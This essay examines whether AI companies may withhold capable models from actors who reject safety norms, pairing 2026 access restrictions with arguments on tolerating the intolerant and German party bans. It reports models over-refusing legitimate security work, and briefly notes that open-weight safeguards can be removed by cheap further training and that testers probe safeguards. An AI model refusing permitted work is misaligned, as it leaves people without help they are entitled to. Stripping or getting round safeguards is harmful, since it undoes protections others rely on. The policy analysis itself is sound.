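# Withholding powerful AI models from actors who reject safety norms

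## What it means to withhold a model, and from whom

The companies that build the most capable AI models do not sell all of them to everyone. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reserved some models for customers they had vetted. Their stated reason was that a model able to find security flaws in software can also help someone exploit them. The US government also intervened, at times by deciding who could be a customer.

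A supplier is the company that provides a model and can decline to provide it. One reason a supplier may turn an applicant away is that the applicant rejects a safety norm, a rule meant to prevent serious harm from AI. Rejecting a norm, or refusal for short, means breaking it or declining to accept it. A security manager who thinks identity checks are only for show but still completes them has not refused, because disagreement alone does not count.

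### Exclusion and its neighbours

Exclusion means denying a particular person, company or state access that others have. Suppliers also hold models back from everyone. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of its model Astra while it strengthened the safeguards, according to its account in *Path to Astra* (2026). The delay treated all customers alike, so it raised no question of fairness between them. An exclusion can also become a general withdrawal. When a US directive of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, the company switched both models off for all customers, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI.

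Limited releases fall somewhere in between. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that in April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large technology and cybersecurity firms access to its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview, under an initiative named Project Glasswing. Nearly everyone else went without, but it would be a stretch to say that Anthropic excluded people who had never heard of the model. Exclusion, as the term is used here, starts when a supplier turns down an applicant or cuts off a customer. If a product is open by default, the supplier has to act to shut someone out, and people will ask why, whereas the supplier of a closed product can do it with much less notice by leaving an application unanswered.

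Declining a single request is different from withholding a model, because the person still has the account and can ask for something else. In OpenAI's own tests with attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra declined 91.5% of the requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol declined 59%.

These limits also affect people doing legitimate work. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that the leading models were declining security teams' requests at high rates. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version for defenders it had vetted. That version completed 95% of advanced cyber requests in OpenAI's internal testing, far more than the standard model, according to Jungco (2026) in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. Conversely, Astra declines a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI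 assesses as higher risk. Two people with accounts can therefore type the same sentence and only one of them gets help, because of who the supplier thinks they are. The other may find this harder to detect than a closed account.

### Four ways to hand over a model

What an exclusion can achieve depends on how much control the supplier keeps after it has handed the model over.

A supplier keeps the most control over a model when it offers it as a chat product, a website or app where people type questions. The model runs on the supplier's machines, and the supplier writes the model's standing instructions and can close an account at any time.

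A programming interface (API) lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. The supplier still holds the model and can monitor traffic or cut the customer off. But the answers may go to the customer's own customers, with whom the supplier has no direct contact.

A restricted model is one that a supplier provides only to approved users, often a version with fewer built-in limits. The scheme that checks users' identity and purpose is called trusted access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* is a current example, open to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists. Another is GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that OpenAI released in November 2026. The International Business Times reported in *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* that requests through the programming interface must by default come from approved networks, and that OpenAI added monitoring specific to cyber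 work. The supplier therefore keeps considerable control, but it gives up much of the protection that the model's own limits provided and depends on having judged the user correctly.

A developer cannot control who uses an open-weight model, which is one whose weights (the numbers it learns in training that determine its behaviour) anyone can download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that the developer cannot recall such a model and that users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it a little further. Licence terms do not help much. The paper notes that Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the Chinese military allegedly used Meta's models anyway.

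A developer cannot keep a particular person from using a model that anyone can download, and this also weakens restrictions on other forms of access. An actor excluded from a restricted model can use an open-weight one instead if it has roughly the same capabilities. RUSI judged in June 2026 that some open-weight models were closing in on the leading closed ones in cyber tests, although the closed models were still better at the most advanced exploitation of flaws. PTI's *Anthropic defends AI access curbs, flags risks of misuse* reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Anthropic's head of global affairs, expects China to keep releasing popular open-weight models. Exclusion therefore probably delays access to a given capability rather than preventing it, and the length of the delay is uncertain.

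### Structured access

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, observed that a trained model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. This requires two sets of controls. "Use controls" govern who may use the system and for what. "Modification and reproduction controls" stop users from altering the system or building their own copy, since otherwise they could remove the use controls.

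Shevlane argues against publishing a model with only the dangerous part held back, because he thinks there is no level of practical knowledge at which a user knows enough to do good but too little to do harm. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code because they worried about offensive output. Only people who could find a substitute for the missing code could use the chatbot, and they had all of its capabilities.

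Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI ran on its own servers for approved users. OpenAI sorted uses into generally safe ones such as extracting keywords, disallowed ones such as spam, and a middle group that it judged case by case. RUSI traces today's limited releases back further, to 2019, when OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages. Shevlane does not count that case, and he seems right not to, because OpenAI gave out the smaller versions as files and so could not control how people used them.

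The obvious objection to withholding models is that it concentrates power in their developers. Shevlane replies that governments can set the rules developers apply, as they do when they forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors. He also argues that giving everyone a copy lets each person use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it. This second reply is a good answer to people who equate open release with democracy. The first holds only if someone other than the developer actually sets the rules, and four years later RUSI found that AI companies were still setting access standards ad hoc.

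Since 2022 suppliers have moved from deciding which uses to allow towards deciding who gets access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a verification programme, expanded on 6 October 2026, with three tiers of access for security professionals. Governments have also become involved in these decisions. O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved.

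### Which rules, and who has to keep them

Safety norms come in three kinds. One limits what a model may be used for, as OpenAI's old ban on using GPT-3 for spam did.

Accepting oversight means letting someone check on you. A bank applies this kind of norm when it asks for a passport before opening an account. According to SecurityBrief UK, OpenAI's conditions for its security programme, Daybreak, include identity verification, account security measures and monitoring. Agreeing to audits by an outside body would also count.

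Standards for development cover how a company builds and tests its own models, not the people who use them. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, a document describing how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Most such measures are voluntary, so in most places a company can refuse them without breaking any law. Practice varies even among companies that have a framework. Özcan and colleagues found that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models of the time without publishing an assessment of them against its own framework.

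A supplier learns of the three kinds of refusal in different ways. It may see a breach of a use limit in its logs. It sees a refusal of oversight immediately, because the applicant will not fill in the form. A breach of a development standard happens inside another company, where the supplier usually cannot see it. An actor who refuses one kind of norm does not necessarily refuse the others. For example, a consultant who rejects monitoring to protect her clients' secrets may have no harmful purpose.

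The actors also differ. A user works with the model directly, like a bookkeeper who has a chatbot draft payment reminders. An intermediary builds on the model or resells it. A typical intermediary is a company whose mathematics tutoring app runs on someone else's model. The security firms that OpenAI calls Daybreak Cyber Partners are also intermediaries, because they use its cyber models to protect their customers. Limits on use apply to an intermediary's customers only if the intermediary passes them on.

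A rival developer trains competing models but may also be a paying customer, as when a software company uses a competitor's chatbot in the office while training its own. Rivals raise a worry that ordinary users do not, which is distillation, or training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Shevlane suggested limiting the number of requests as a defence. Development standards also apply mainly to rivals, since ordinary users do not train models.

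One company can be several of these things at once. Cursor, a coding tool that offers other companies' models, was only an intermediary until August 2026, when it was bought by SpaceX, which also owns OpenAI's competitor xAI. OpenAI then announced that it would stop supplying Cursor because it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms. Its reasons included Elon Musk's admission under oath that xAI had broken those terms, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. OpenAI dropped the plan in December, when the two companies reached a new agreement with stronger protections, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. The tool, now named Grok Build, still offers OpenAI's models.

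RUSI instead divides actors by purpose into governments, independent evaluators and cyber defenders. The evaluators' job includes trying to defeat a model's safeguards, which can look a lot like misuse in a supplier's logs.

### What changed in 2026

Suppliers had worried about dangerous capabilities before. Bengio and colleagues write that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But hacking was the main concern that pushed suppliers towards choosing between customers.

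*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which the Institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The Institute therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems it already had access to, and said it could not tell how the model would fare against well-defended ones.

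The April figures were out of date by May. A newer version of Mythos had finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second one that the earlier version had failed to finish in 3 of 10, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The Institute had estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened that to 4.7 months in February 2026. The newest models did better than even the shorter estimate predicted, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

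According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, some people thought the alarm was overdone because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch led to no catastrophe. A few weeks without a catastrophe are weak evidence about rare disasters. The similar benchmark results are harder for a supplier to answer, because withholding one model protects less when customers can get a similar one elsewhere.

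On 7 August OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached "Critical", a level in the company's own risk framework. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached it. A model at this level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The evidence included a chain of exploits Astra built that escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. That is a much harder target than the weakly defended network in the UK test. OpenAI was assessing its own model, so its conclusion deserves less weight than an outside measurement would.

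Two days later, OpenAI released Astra anyway, describing it in its *Safety overview* (2026) as the most capable model it had broadly deployed. It restricted only the advanced cyber features, which were at first available to a small group of testers. Anthropic had withheld all of Mythos Preview. In June, it argued in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had.

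Cuéllar defends Anthropic's restrictions on the grounds that some of the same capabilities are used both to find flaws and to exploit them. Both companies face this difficulty. If the two skills could be separated, the companies could remove the skill of exploiting flaws and sell the model to anyone. A supplier that wants defenders but not attackers to have the shared capabilities has to tell defenders from attackers.

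### The questions a decision has to answer

Anyone who decides on an exclusion, whether a company or a government, takes a position on each of the following, often without saying so.

1. Does a person who rejects a shared rule lose some of the claim to toleration that others have under it?
2. If so, does that carry over from political rights to the use of a company's AI model?
3. Which norms are important enough to exclude someone over, and what conduct counts as refusing them?
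4. How can a supplier tell good applicants from dangerous ones, and how many wrongful exclusions, of people who would have used the model acceptably, should it put up with?
5. When should a company answer for its owners, and what stops an excluded party from getting in through someone else's account?
6. Would the supplier have made the same decision if the excluded party were not a competitor or a critic?
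7. Who keeps the list of the excluded, and who hears their appeals?
8. Can a supplier offer access in return for inspection, meaning checks by an outside body that the rules are being kept?
9. Taking all of this together, when is it right to withhold a model?

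## Whether refusing shared rules forfeits a claim to tolerance

Liberal philosophers have long argued about what a tolerant society owes to people who would not tolerate others. Their usual examples are a church that would outlaw other churches if it governed and a party that would abolish elections if it won one. In this debate, tolerating something means putting up with it despite objecting to it and having the power to stop it. They disagree about whether an intolerant group loses its claim to tolerance because of what it believes, because of what it does, or only once it becomes dangerous.

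### Popper's paradox

The philosopher Karl Popper named the paradox of tolerance in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). A society that tolerates everyone also tolerates people who want to end tolerance, and if they succeed, tolerance disappears. Popper concluded that tolerant people should claim a right not to tolerate the intolerant.

People often quote Popper's conclusion about tolerating the intolerant without the condition he attached to it. He thought it would be "most unwise" to suppress intolerant philosophies as long as others could answer them with argument and public opinion could keep them in check. He wanted to reserve the right to suppress them because the leaders of an intolerant movement may forbid their followers to listen to argument and teach them to reply with fists or pistols. On this reading, a group loses its claim to tolerance when it gives up argument for force,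 not merely when it holds intolerant opinions.

Mounk, in *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, points out that Popper put the paradox of tolerance in a footnote and barely returned to it, and argues that Popper did not advocate censorship. That fits most of the footnote, but in its last sentences Popper says that any movement that preaches intolerance should count as outside the law, and that incitement to intolerance should be a crime, like incitement to murder. He may have meant only speech that urges people to act, which would fit the comparison with murder, but he did not say so. A government that wanted to ban a party for its speeches could quote him without much distortion.

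Popper also did not say who decides that argument has failed. He called suppressing an intolerant group too early "unwise", which is advice to the tolerant about their own interests, so we cannot tell from it whether they would also wrong that group.

### Rawls on complaining and restricting

The American philosopher John Rawls took up that moral question in section 35 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He treated three questions separately: whether an intolerant sect may complain if others do not tolerate it, when others may restrict it, and for what purpose.

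Rawls thinks an intolerant sect has no right to complain if it is not tolerated. He understands a complaint as a good-faith protest that someone has broken a principle both sides accept. A sect that would close every other church does not accept equal religious liberty, so it cannot appeal to that principle when someone closes its own.

A believer might answer that he is making no exception for himself, because he thinks everyone, himself included, should obey God and accept the truth. Rawls replies with a thought experiment he calls the original position, in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing their own religion, wealth or social position. Nobody in that situation would agree to let one interpretation of religious truth bind everyone, since it might be someone else's. They would each keep the right to decide what their religion required of them. Rawls can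 therefore grant that everyone ought to obey God and still deny that this gives any person or institution the authority to settle what God wants from other people.

Even if the sect is badly placed to complain of intolerance, it does not follow that others may suppress it. Stealing a habitual thief's bicycle is still theft, and the police should investigate. Citizens outside the sect can likewise object that the state has denied someone equal liberty without sufficient reason. Rawls adds that citizens have a duty to uphold a just constitution, and that another person's inclination to act unjustly does not by itself release them from it.

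Rawls argues that tolerant citizens may restrict an intolerant sect's freedom only when they "sincerely and with reason" believe that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger. This rules out both unfounded panic and insincere pretexts. He derives the permission from self-preservation, which nobody in the original position would agree to give up. Even without such danger, the state can make the sect respect other people's rights. For example, it can stop members from disrupting a rival congregation's service while leaving them free to preach against that congregation.

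Rawls also cares about what sort of evidence supports the fear. Locke refused to tolerate Catholics and atheists because he thought they could not be relied on to honor the bonds of civil society. Rousseau wanted to exclude sects that taught outsiders were damned, since he believed nobody could live in peace with people they thought damned. Rawls thinks experience has proved both men wrong, at least as a general matter. When a restriction rests on a prediction about public order, as theirs did, its targets can use experience to dispute it. Aquinas defended executing heretics on the ground that corrupting the faith was worse than forging money, and no amount of peaceful coexistence with heretics could have counted against that.

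Rawls allows a government to restrict a group's freedom only to protect equal liberty under a just constitution, not to increase the total amount of freedom.

### Why just institutions might win over the intolerant

Rawls also argued for patience on the grounds that people tend to become loyal over time to a just constitution that protects their liberties and benefits them. An intolerant sect that grows up under such a constitution should therefore gradually lose its intolerance, and suppressing the sect would cut that process short.

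Rawls allowed for two exceptions. The sect may be strong enough at the start to impose its will, or it may grow too fast for loyalty to develop. He called this a practical dilemma that philosophy alone cannot resolve.

The argument depends on a psychological claim, for which section 35 offers no historical evidence. Michael Walzer claimed less in *On Toleration* (1997), observing that many religious minorities that benefit from toleration are themselves intolerant in some respects, but may learn at least to behave as if they were tolerant. That would be enough to keep the peace. Both versions work best where institutions are already secure, so a new democracy with a large hostile party has less reason to wait than an old democracy with a small one.

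### Reasonable citizens and the containment of unreasonable doctrines

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls assumed that free people will never agree on religion or morality. He hoped they could still share a willingness to live together on fair terms, and he called people with that willingness "reasonable".

In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) defines reasonable people by two traits. They offer others fair terms of cooperation and keep to them, even when doing so is against their interests, if others do too. They also accept what he calls the burdens of judgment, the ordinary difficulties that lead careful people to different conclusions, such as conflicting evidence and different life experiences. So they do not treat everyone who disagrees with them as stupid or wicked.

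People can meet this definition while thinking that a law is badly wrong. Rawls gives the example of Catholics who lose a vote on the right to abortion. They need not exercise the right themselves and can keep arguing against it. They would act unreasonably if they resisted the law by force, because they would be imposing their doctrine on fellow citizens who had, not unreasonably, rejected it.

A doctrine is unreasonable if it cannot support equal basic liberties. The essay's examples include the divine right of kings, dictatorship and many fundamentalist religious doctrines. Rawls had written in *Political Liberalism* that such doctrines set a liberal society "the practical task of containing them—like war and disease". Pennanen's *Political Liberalism and the Preventive Containment of Unreasonable Beliefs and Behavior* quotes this remark and notes that Rawls never specified what he meant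 by "contain".

Quarantining people who hold unreasonable doctrines, as the comparison with disease suggests, would be hard to reconcile with the rest of what Rawls wrote. In the 1997 essay, he denied that unreasonable doctrines need a separate account of toleration. He held that the same principles of justice apply to reasonable and unreasonable doctrines, and that what matters is the conduct those principles permit. Pennanen adds that Rawls thought even subversive political speech should be free except in a constitutional emergency. This is close to Rawls's 1971 position that the state should watch for danger and otherwise leave the holders of unreasonable doctrines alone.

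### Quong's argument that nobody has a right to be unreasonable

Jonathan Quong, a political philosopher in Rawls's tradition, would let the state step in earlier. He set out his case in "The Rights of Unreasonable Citizens" (2004) and developed it in *Liberalism Without Perfection* (2011). In the book, he counts citizens as unreasonable if they reject any of three ideas: that society should be a fair system of cooperation for mutual benefit, that citizens are free and equal, and that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about how to live. Citizens who accept all three but do not give them priority when deciding how to act are also unreasonable.

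Quong distinguishes the people who hold rights from the people to whom the state must justify them. Unreasonable citizens have the normal rights and benefits of citizenship. But when liberals work out what those rights should be, they need not look for terms that a racist could accept, because his rejection of equality does not count.

Quong then argues that the state may sometimes act to stop unreasonable ideas from spreading, even before there is an immediate danger. The aim would be to keep society stable over the long run by preserving citizens' commitment to fair cooperation. How far the state may go depends on the threat. He thinks reclusive communities such as the Amish pose little threat, while unreasonable groups that are active in politics pose more. He would also allow the state to intervene in schooling that stunts a child's ability to understand and act on principles of justice,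 even if the threat to the wider society is low.

His most controversial claim is that rights do not protect the pursuit of unreasonable aims. In an interview with Marshall in *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, he says that neo-Nazis have no protected right to march through the streets claiming that other citizens lack equal standing. He compares such a march to stealing people's property because their interests supposedly do not matter. He argues that rights exist to serve fair cooperation between equals, so they cannot cover an activity whose whole aim is to deny it. Parents who choose an illiberal religious school differ because they are also pursuing reasonable interests, which the state has to weigh.

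Pennanen concludes that the question is how serious a threat is, and that Quong therefore adds no grounds for restriction beyond those Rawls gave. This seems a little unfair to Quong. Rawls thinks the marchers have a right that the state may override only in an emergency, whereas Quong denies that they have this right at all, so a much smaller threat can be enough to justify restricting them.

Steiner, in *Unreasonableness and Rights*, objects to the grounds of Quong's argument. He thinks the state may prohibit unreasonable conduct because it violates other people's rights, not because it is unreasonable. This looks like the safer test, since it requires a government to identify whose right the marchers are violating. Marchers who threaten the residents of a street would fail it. To prohibit a march that only expresses contempt for the residents, a government would have to argue openly that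 people have a right against such contempt.

### Whether the reasonable define the category to suit themselves

Critics suspect that this approach is circular because liberals define a reasonable person, find that their opponents do not meet the definition, and then consult only one another about whether the result is fair.

Political liberals hold that nobody may use a doctrine to justify political power unless all reasonable citizens could accept it. Estlund (1998), in *The Insularity of the Reasonable*, argues that this principle must pass its own test, since it is itself part of the justification. He asks what would happen if redheads took the place of the reasonable. A principle that allowed only doctrines acceptable to all redheads would fail its own test, because many redheads would see no reason to give redheads that authority. To avoid ruling itself out, the principle must pick a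 group whose members all accept that their group has this authority.

That standard is low, since a sufficiently arrogant sect could meet it too. Estlund concludes that political liberals cannot defend their principle merely by pointing out that reasonable people accept it, and must claim that it is true. He is sympathetic to political liberalism and thinks it can make this one claim. But liberals who exclude the unreasonable are then relying on a moral view they believe is correct, so they should not present the exclusion as neutral.

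Quong more or less agrees. He tells Marshall that any justification of liberalism has to start from some moral ideas, and he doubts that anyone could justify liberalism to people who reject basic equality. He compares doing so to trying to show someone why they should be moral without using any moral notions.

It is a fair answer to anyone who demands a starting point with no moral content. Matt Sleat's criticism, which Pennanen reports, is instead about authority. If some people want to keep a whole cake for themselves, it makes sense to ignore their wishes when working out fair slices, but it is less clear how this gives anyone the authority to force them to accept the result.

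One reply comes from Quong's account of authority. In the Marshall interview he describes a road accident where one bystander is a doctor. The others ought to follow her instructions because they already have a duty to help the injured, and they will do that better under her direction. Similarly, a law can bind people who reject it if it helps them do what they already owe to others. The reply only works if people can have duties they deny having. Most of us believe that people have a duty not to murder even if they deny it, but this kind of claim becomes harder to believe as the list of duties gets longer.

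The practical danger is that the list of people excluded grows. According to Pennanen, Martha Nussbaum has argued that Rawls's standards for a reasonable doctrine would exclude major religions whose followers respect their fellow citizens. Anthony Laden, another critic he discusses, thinks powerful people can wrong others by imposing an identity on them even when everyone is arguing in good faith. Restriction may also make matters worse, because people excluded from public debate talk more with those who already agree with them. Cass Sunstein's research on group discussion suggests that people who have only such conversations move towards more extreme positions.

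The category may still be useful, but these problems give some reason to keep the definition short and to look for conduct that an outsider could check, instead of asking reasonable people to recognise one another.

### Militant democracy

Lawyers faced the same problem more urgently in the 1930s. Karl Loewenstein, a German constitutional lawyer who had fled to the United States, published "Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights" in 1937. His title gave a name to the doctrine that a democracy may restrict the political rights of people who would abolish it.

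Loewenstein thought fascism was mainly a technique for winning power. Fascists used elections, free speech and parliamentary immunity to get into office, and their opponents let them, out of respect for the rules. He catalogued the defences European democracies had begun to adopt, including bans on subversive parties, private militias and political uniforms. He wanted democracies to use such measures energetically, and accepted that this might temporarily violate fundamental principles.

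He had watched his own country's democracy collapse, so his impatience is easy to understand. But in his article he wrote far more about how to start restricting people than about how to stop. It is also unclear whether the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the wars, fell because it lacked the power to ban its enemies. German authorities banned the Nazi party after Hitler's failed coup of 1923, and Hitler refounded it in 1925. The government banned the party's stormtroopers in April 1932, and a new government lifted the ban that June. So politicians had these powers but used them inconsistently. This could mean that bans do not work or that these ended too soon, and a single case cannot settle which.

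In *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014), Alexander Kirshner supplies the limits that Loewenstein had left out. He starts from the claim that anti-democrats have the same interest in political participation as everyone else, because they too have to obey the laws. Their contempt for other people's votes does not change that. When a democracy stops them from taking part, it becomes less democratic, even if it had good reason to act.

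Kirshner argues that defenders of democracy should act against people who are interfering with others' ability to take part, and should do no more than is needed to stop the interference. He rejects using restrictions to create a purer democracy made up only of democrats. He also thinks that those who impose a restriction remain responsible for its harms and for bringing its targets back into ordinary politics.

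One of his cases is the British National Party, a far-right party that admitted only white members. Britain's equality commission took it to court over this in 2009. The remedy addressed only the discrimination, so the party had to change its membership rules but continued to contest elections.

Kirshner and Rawls reach similar conclusions. Rawls says that the intolerant cannot complain, but that others must still leave them alone most of the time. Kirshner, however, says they can complain, because they lose something to which they had a claim. His view has the advantage of explaining why a government should compensate for a mistake or end a ban that is no longer necessary. Its weakness is that a movement may do little to violate anyone's rights until it wins power, and by then nobody may be able to intervene.

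### Three decisions of the German Constitutional Court

West Germany wrote militant democracy into its constitution, the Basic Law of 1949. Article 21 allows the Federal Constitutional Court to declare a party unconstitutional if it seeks, through its aims or its supporters' behaviour, to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order". The term covers the system's core principles, including human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. Only this court can ban a party, and at least two thirds of the judges on the panel must agree.

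The Court banned the Communist Party of Germany, the KPD, in August 1956, almost five years after the federal government had applied for the ban. The judges held that a party could be banned only if it both rejected the constitution's principles and took an actively combative, aggressive stance towards the existing order. A party pursuing a fixed intention to fight the democratic order met this test even if it had no prospect of achieving its aim in the foreseeable future. The KPD had won 2.2% of the vote in the 1953 federal election and lost all its seats in parliament.

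The Court dissolved the party, confiscated its property and banned any replacement. The KPD complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which rejected the case in 1957. The Commission relied on a clause in the European Convention on Human Rights that bars anyone from using Convention rights to destroy the rights of others. The decision comes close to turning Rawls's answer about complaints into law, but it omits his second step, in which the state must still show a danger.

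The next major case concerned the National Democratic Party (NPD), a far-right party founded in 1964. A first attempt to ban it failed in 2003 because the security services had informants in the party's leadership, which made it hard to know how much of the party's conduct was its own. The chamber of parliament that represents the German states applied again for a ban in 2013, and the Court decided the case in January 2017.

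The judges found that the NPD wanted to abolish the democratic order and was working systematically towards a state for an ethnically defined people, which would deny equal dignity to everyone else. They nevertheless refused to ban it. They expressly abandoned the Court's reasoning in the KPD case and held that a party "seeks" to abolish the order only if there are concrete and weighty indications that it could succeed. The NPD had fewer than 6,000 members, about 350 seats on local councils and none in any state parliament. In more than fifty years, it had never entered the federal parliament.

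Under the new test, the state need not wait for an immediate danger, and could ban a party with a realistic chance of success years before it was close to power. Critics still worry that a party may quickly go from too weak to ban to too popular to ban, which is Rawls's problem of the sect that grows too fast. The Court answered that a party ban is meant to prevent danger, not to punish opinions. That seems right in principle, but it leaves judges to forecast elections, which they have no special skill at doing.

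The judges had also remarked that parliament could amend the constitution to allow milder measures, and it did so within months. Under the new paragraph of Article 21, a party loses its state funding if it is "oriented" towards undermining or abolishing the democratic order. Parliament chose "oriented" over "seeks" so that the Court would not have to find that the party had any chance of success.

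In January 2024 the Court applied the new rule to the NPD, which had renamed itself Die Heimat ("The Homeland") the year before, and excluded it from state funding for six years. The judges again held that hostile opinions were not enough and that the party had to be working systematically towards its goal, but they did not consider whether it might succeed.

| | KPD, 1956 | NPD, 2017 | Die Heimat, 2024 |
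|---|---|---|---|
| Measure requested | Ban | Ban | Loss of state funding |
| Aims hostile to the democratic order | Required and found | Required and found | Required and found |
| Conduct | Actively combative stance | Systematic work towards the aims | Systematic work towards the aims |
| Possible success | Not required | Required, not found | Not required |
| Result | Party dissolved | Party stayed legal | Funding and tax benefits withdrawn for six years |

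### Banning a party and withdrawing its money

After these decisions, German law requires that a party have some possibility of achieving its aims before the Court may ban it, but does not require this when the state only wants to stop funding it. The obvious justification is that losing funding is less serious. A party without state money can still campaign, hold seats and win votes, so a mistaken decision by the Court does less damage and is easier to repair. A ban also dissolves the party permanently, whereas the state must apply again after six years if it wants to keep withholding funds.

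Claiming public funding also differs from resisting a ban because the party is asking other citizens, including those whose equal status it denies, to pay for its campaign, not just asking the state to leave it alone. A person can consistently think that neo-Nazis should be free to print leaflets and that taxpayers should not pay for them.

This argument is good but weaker than it looks, because a party that loses state funding competes at a disadvantage against parties that keep theirs. Germany allocates the funding according to parties' votes and the money they raise from members and donors. The Court accepted that withdrawing it interferes with equal opportunity between parties, but held that the constitution permits this. Rawls says public financing of elections follows directly from deliberative democracy, because private money otherwise distorts debate. Anyone who agrees with him should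 regard the funding as part of fair competition and want a serious reason for withdrawing it.

Philosophers who allow restrictions only in response to danger may be unable to approve of the 2024 decision. Rawls allows restrictions on liberty only when free institutions are at risk, and the Court had already found that this party was too weak to threaten them. Kirshner would ask whose participation the party was obstructing. The decision fits Quong's account better, because on that account the party has no right to public help in pursuing an unreasonable aim. A follower of Rawls could defend the decision only by arguing that a subsidy is not a basic liberty, which is plausible but in some tension with what Rawls wrote about the financing of elections.

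I think most liberals would say the lower test is tolerable because so much of the procedure stayed the same. The state still had to prove hostile aims and organised conduct to the country's highest court, and two thirds of the judges had to agree.

In 2018 the town of Wetzlar tried to restrict the NPD without that procedure. It refused to rent the party its municipal hall for a campaign event, although other parties could use the hall. The NPD won in court, and the Constitutional Court ordered the town to comply, but Wetzlar still kept the hall closed. The NPD was a legal party, and the town council had no authority to decide on its own that it should have fewer rights than the others. This was true even though use of a hall matters much less to a party than its existence or annual funding, and even though many residents no doubt approved.

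## Whether that argument applies to access to AI models

Philosophers developed the case against tolerating the intolerant with churches and political parties in mind. A company that wants an AI model but won't let the supplier monitor its use is rarely much like either. It may have promised its clients confidentiality or think that monitoring catches nobody, and it has no wish to silence or outlaw anyone. If the supplier has a good reason to turn the company away, it is probably the risk to other people, which calls for a different argument.

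### Where the comparison fails

Rawls's intolerant sect claims a freedom that it would deny to others, but an applicant who refuses monitoring may think that suppliers should monitor nobody, and be content for her competitors to use the model on the same terms. The sect is more like a developer that forbids others to train on its models' answers while insisting on its own freedom to train on theirs.

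A group's small size is also less reassuring with AI than it was with the NPD. A party has to win over millions of people before it can abolish anything, which gives its opponents time to notice and respond, but someone with a model that can find and exploit software flaws can do harm without persuading anyone. Rawls's advice to be patient is therefore riskier when applied to AI.

On the other hand, a customer who cannot get a model usually loses less than the supporters of a banned party, because she loses only a product and can often buy a similar one. But a company makes the decision, without a court's independence or procedures.

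Some applicants do fit the older argument. A security ministry that wants a model to track dissidents, or a faction that wants help with a coup, aims to take away other people's liberty, so Loewenstein's worries about fascists apply with little change. Such applicants are probably a small share of those suppliers turn away.

### Harm and risk

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others. Under this harm principle, an applicant's beliefs about AI safety do not matter. Mill thought people should be free to claim in print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state could punish someone for shouting it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

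He also discussed the sale of poisons, which resembles the suppliers' problem because poisons have both innocent and murderous uses. He opposed making every buyer get a doctor's certificate, because that would make poisons expensive or impossible to obtain for legitimate purposes. Instead, he wanted sellers to record who bought what, and for what stated purpose. The identity checks in trusted access schemes are fairly similar. Monitoring goes further, because the supplier also watches how the customer uses the model. A supplier might answer that a misused model could harm far more people at once than a bottle of arsenic could.

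Most risky acts harm nobody. A drunk driver usually gets home safely, yet few people think the police must wait until he hits someone. The harm principle therefore has to cover risk as well. Since almost everything people do carries some risk, it must also include a test for which risks others may forbid.

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people may forbid an epileptic to drive, for their own security, only if they compensate him for the disadvantage. He rejected the assumption that they must either have the right to forbid it and owe him nothing, or lack the right altogether. His view is attractive partly because it makes cautious people take account of the burden they place on others. If the added security is worth less to them than driving is worth to him, they will not be willing to pay enough, and he will keep driving.

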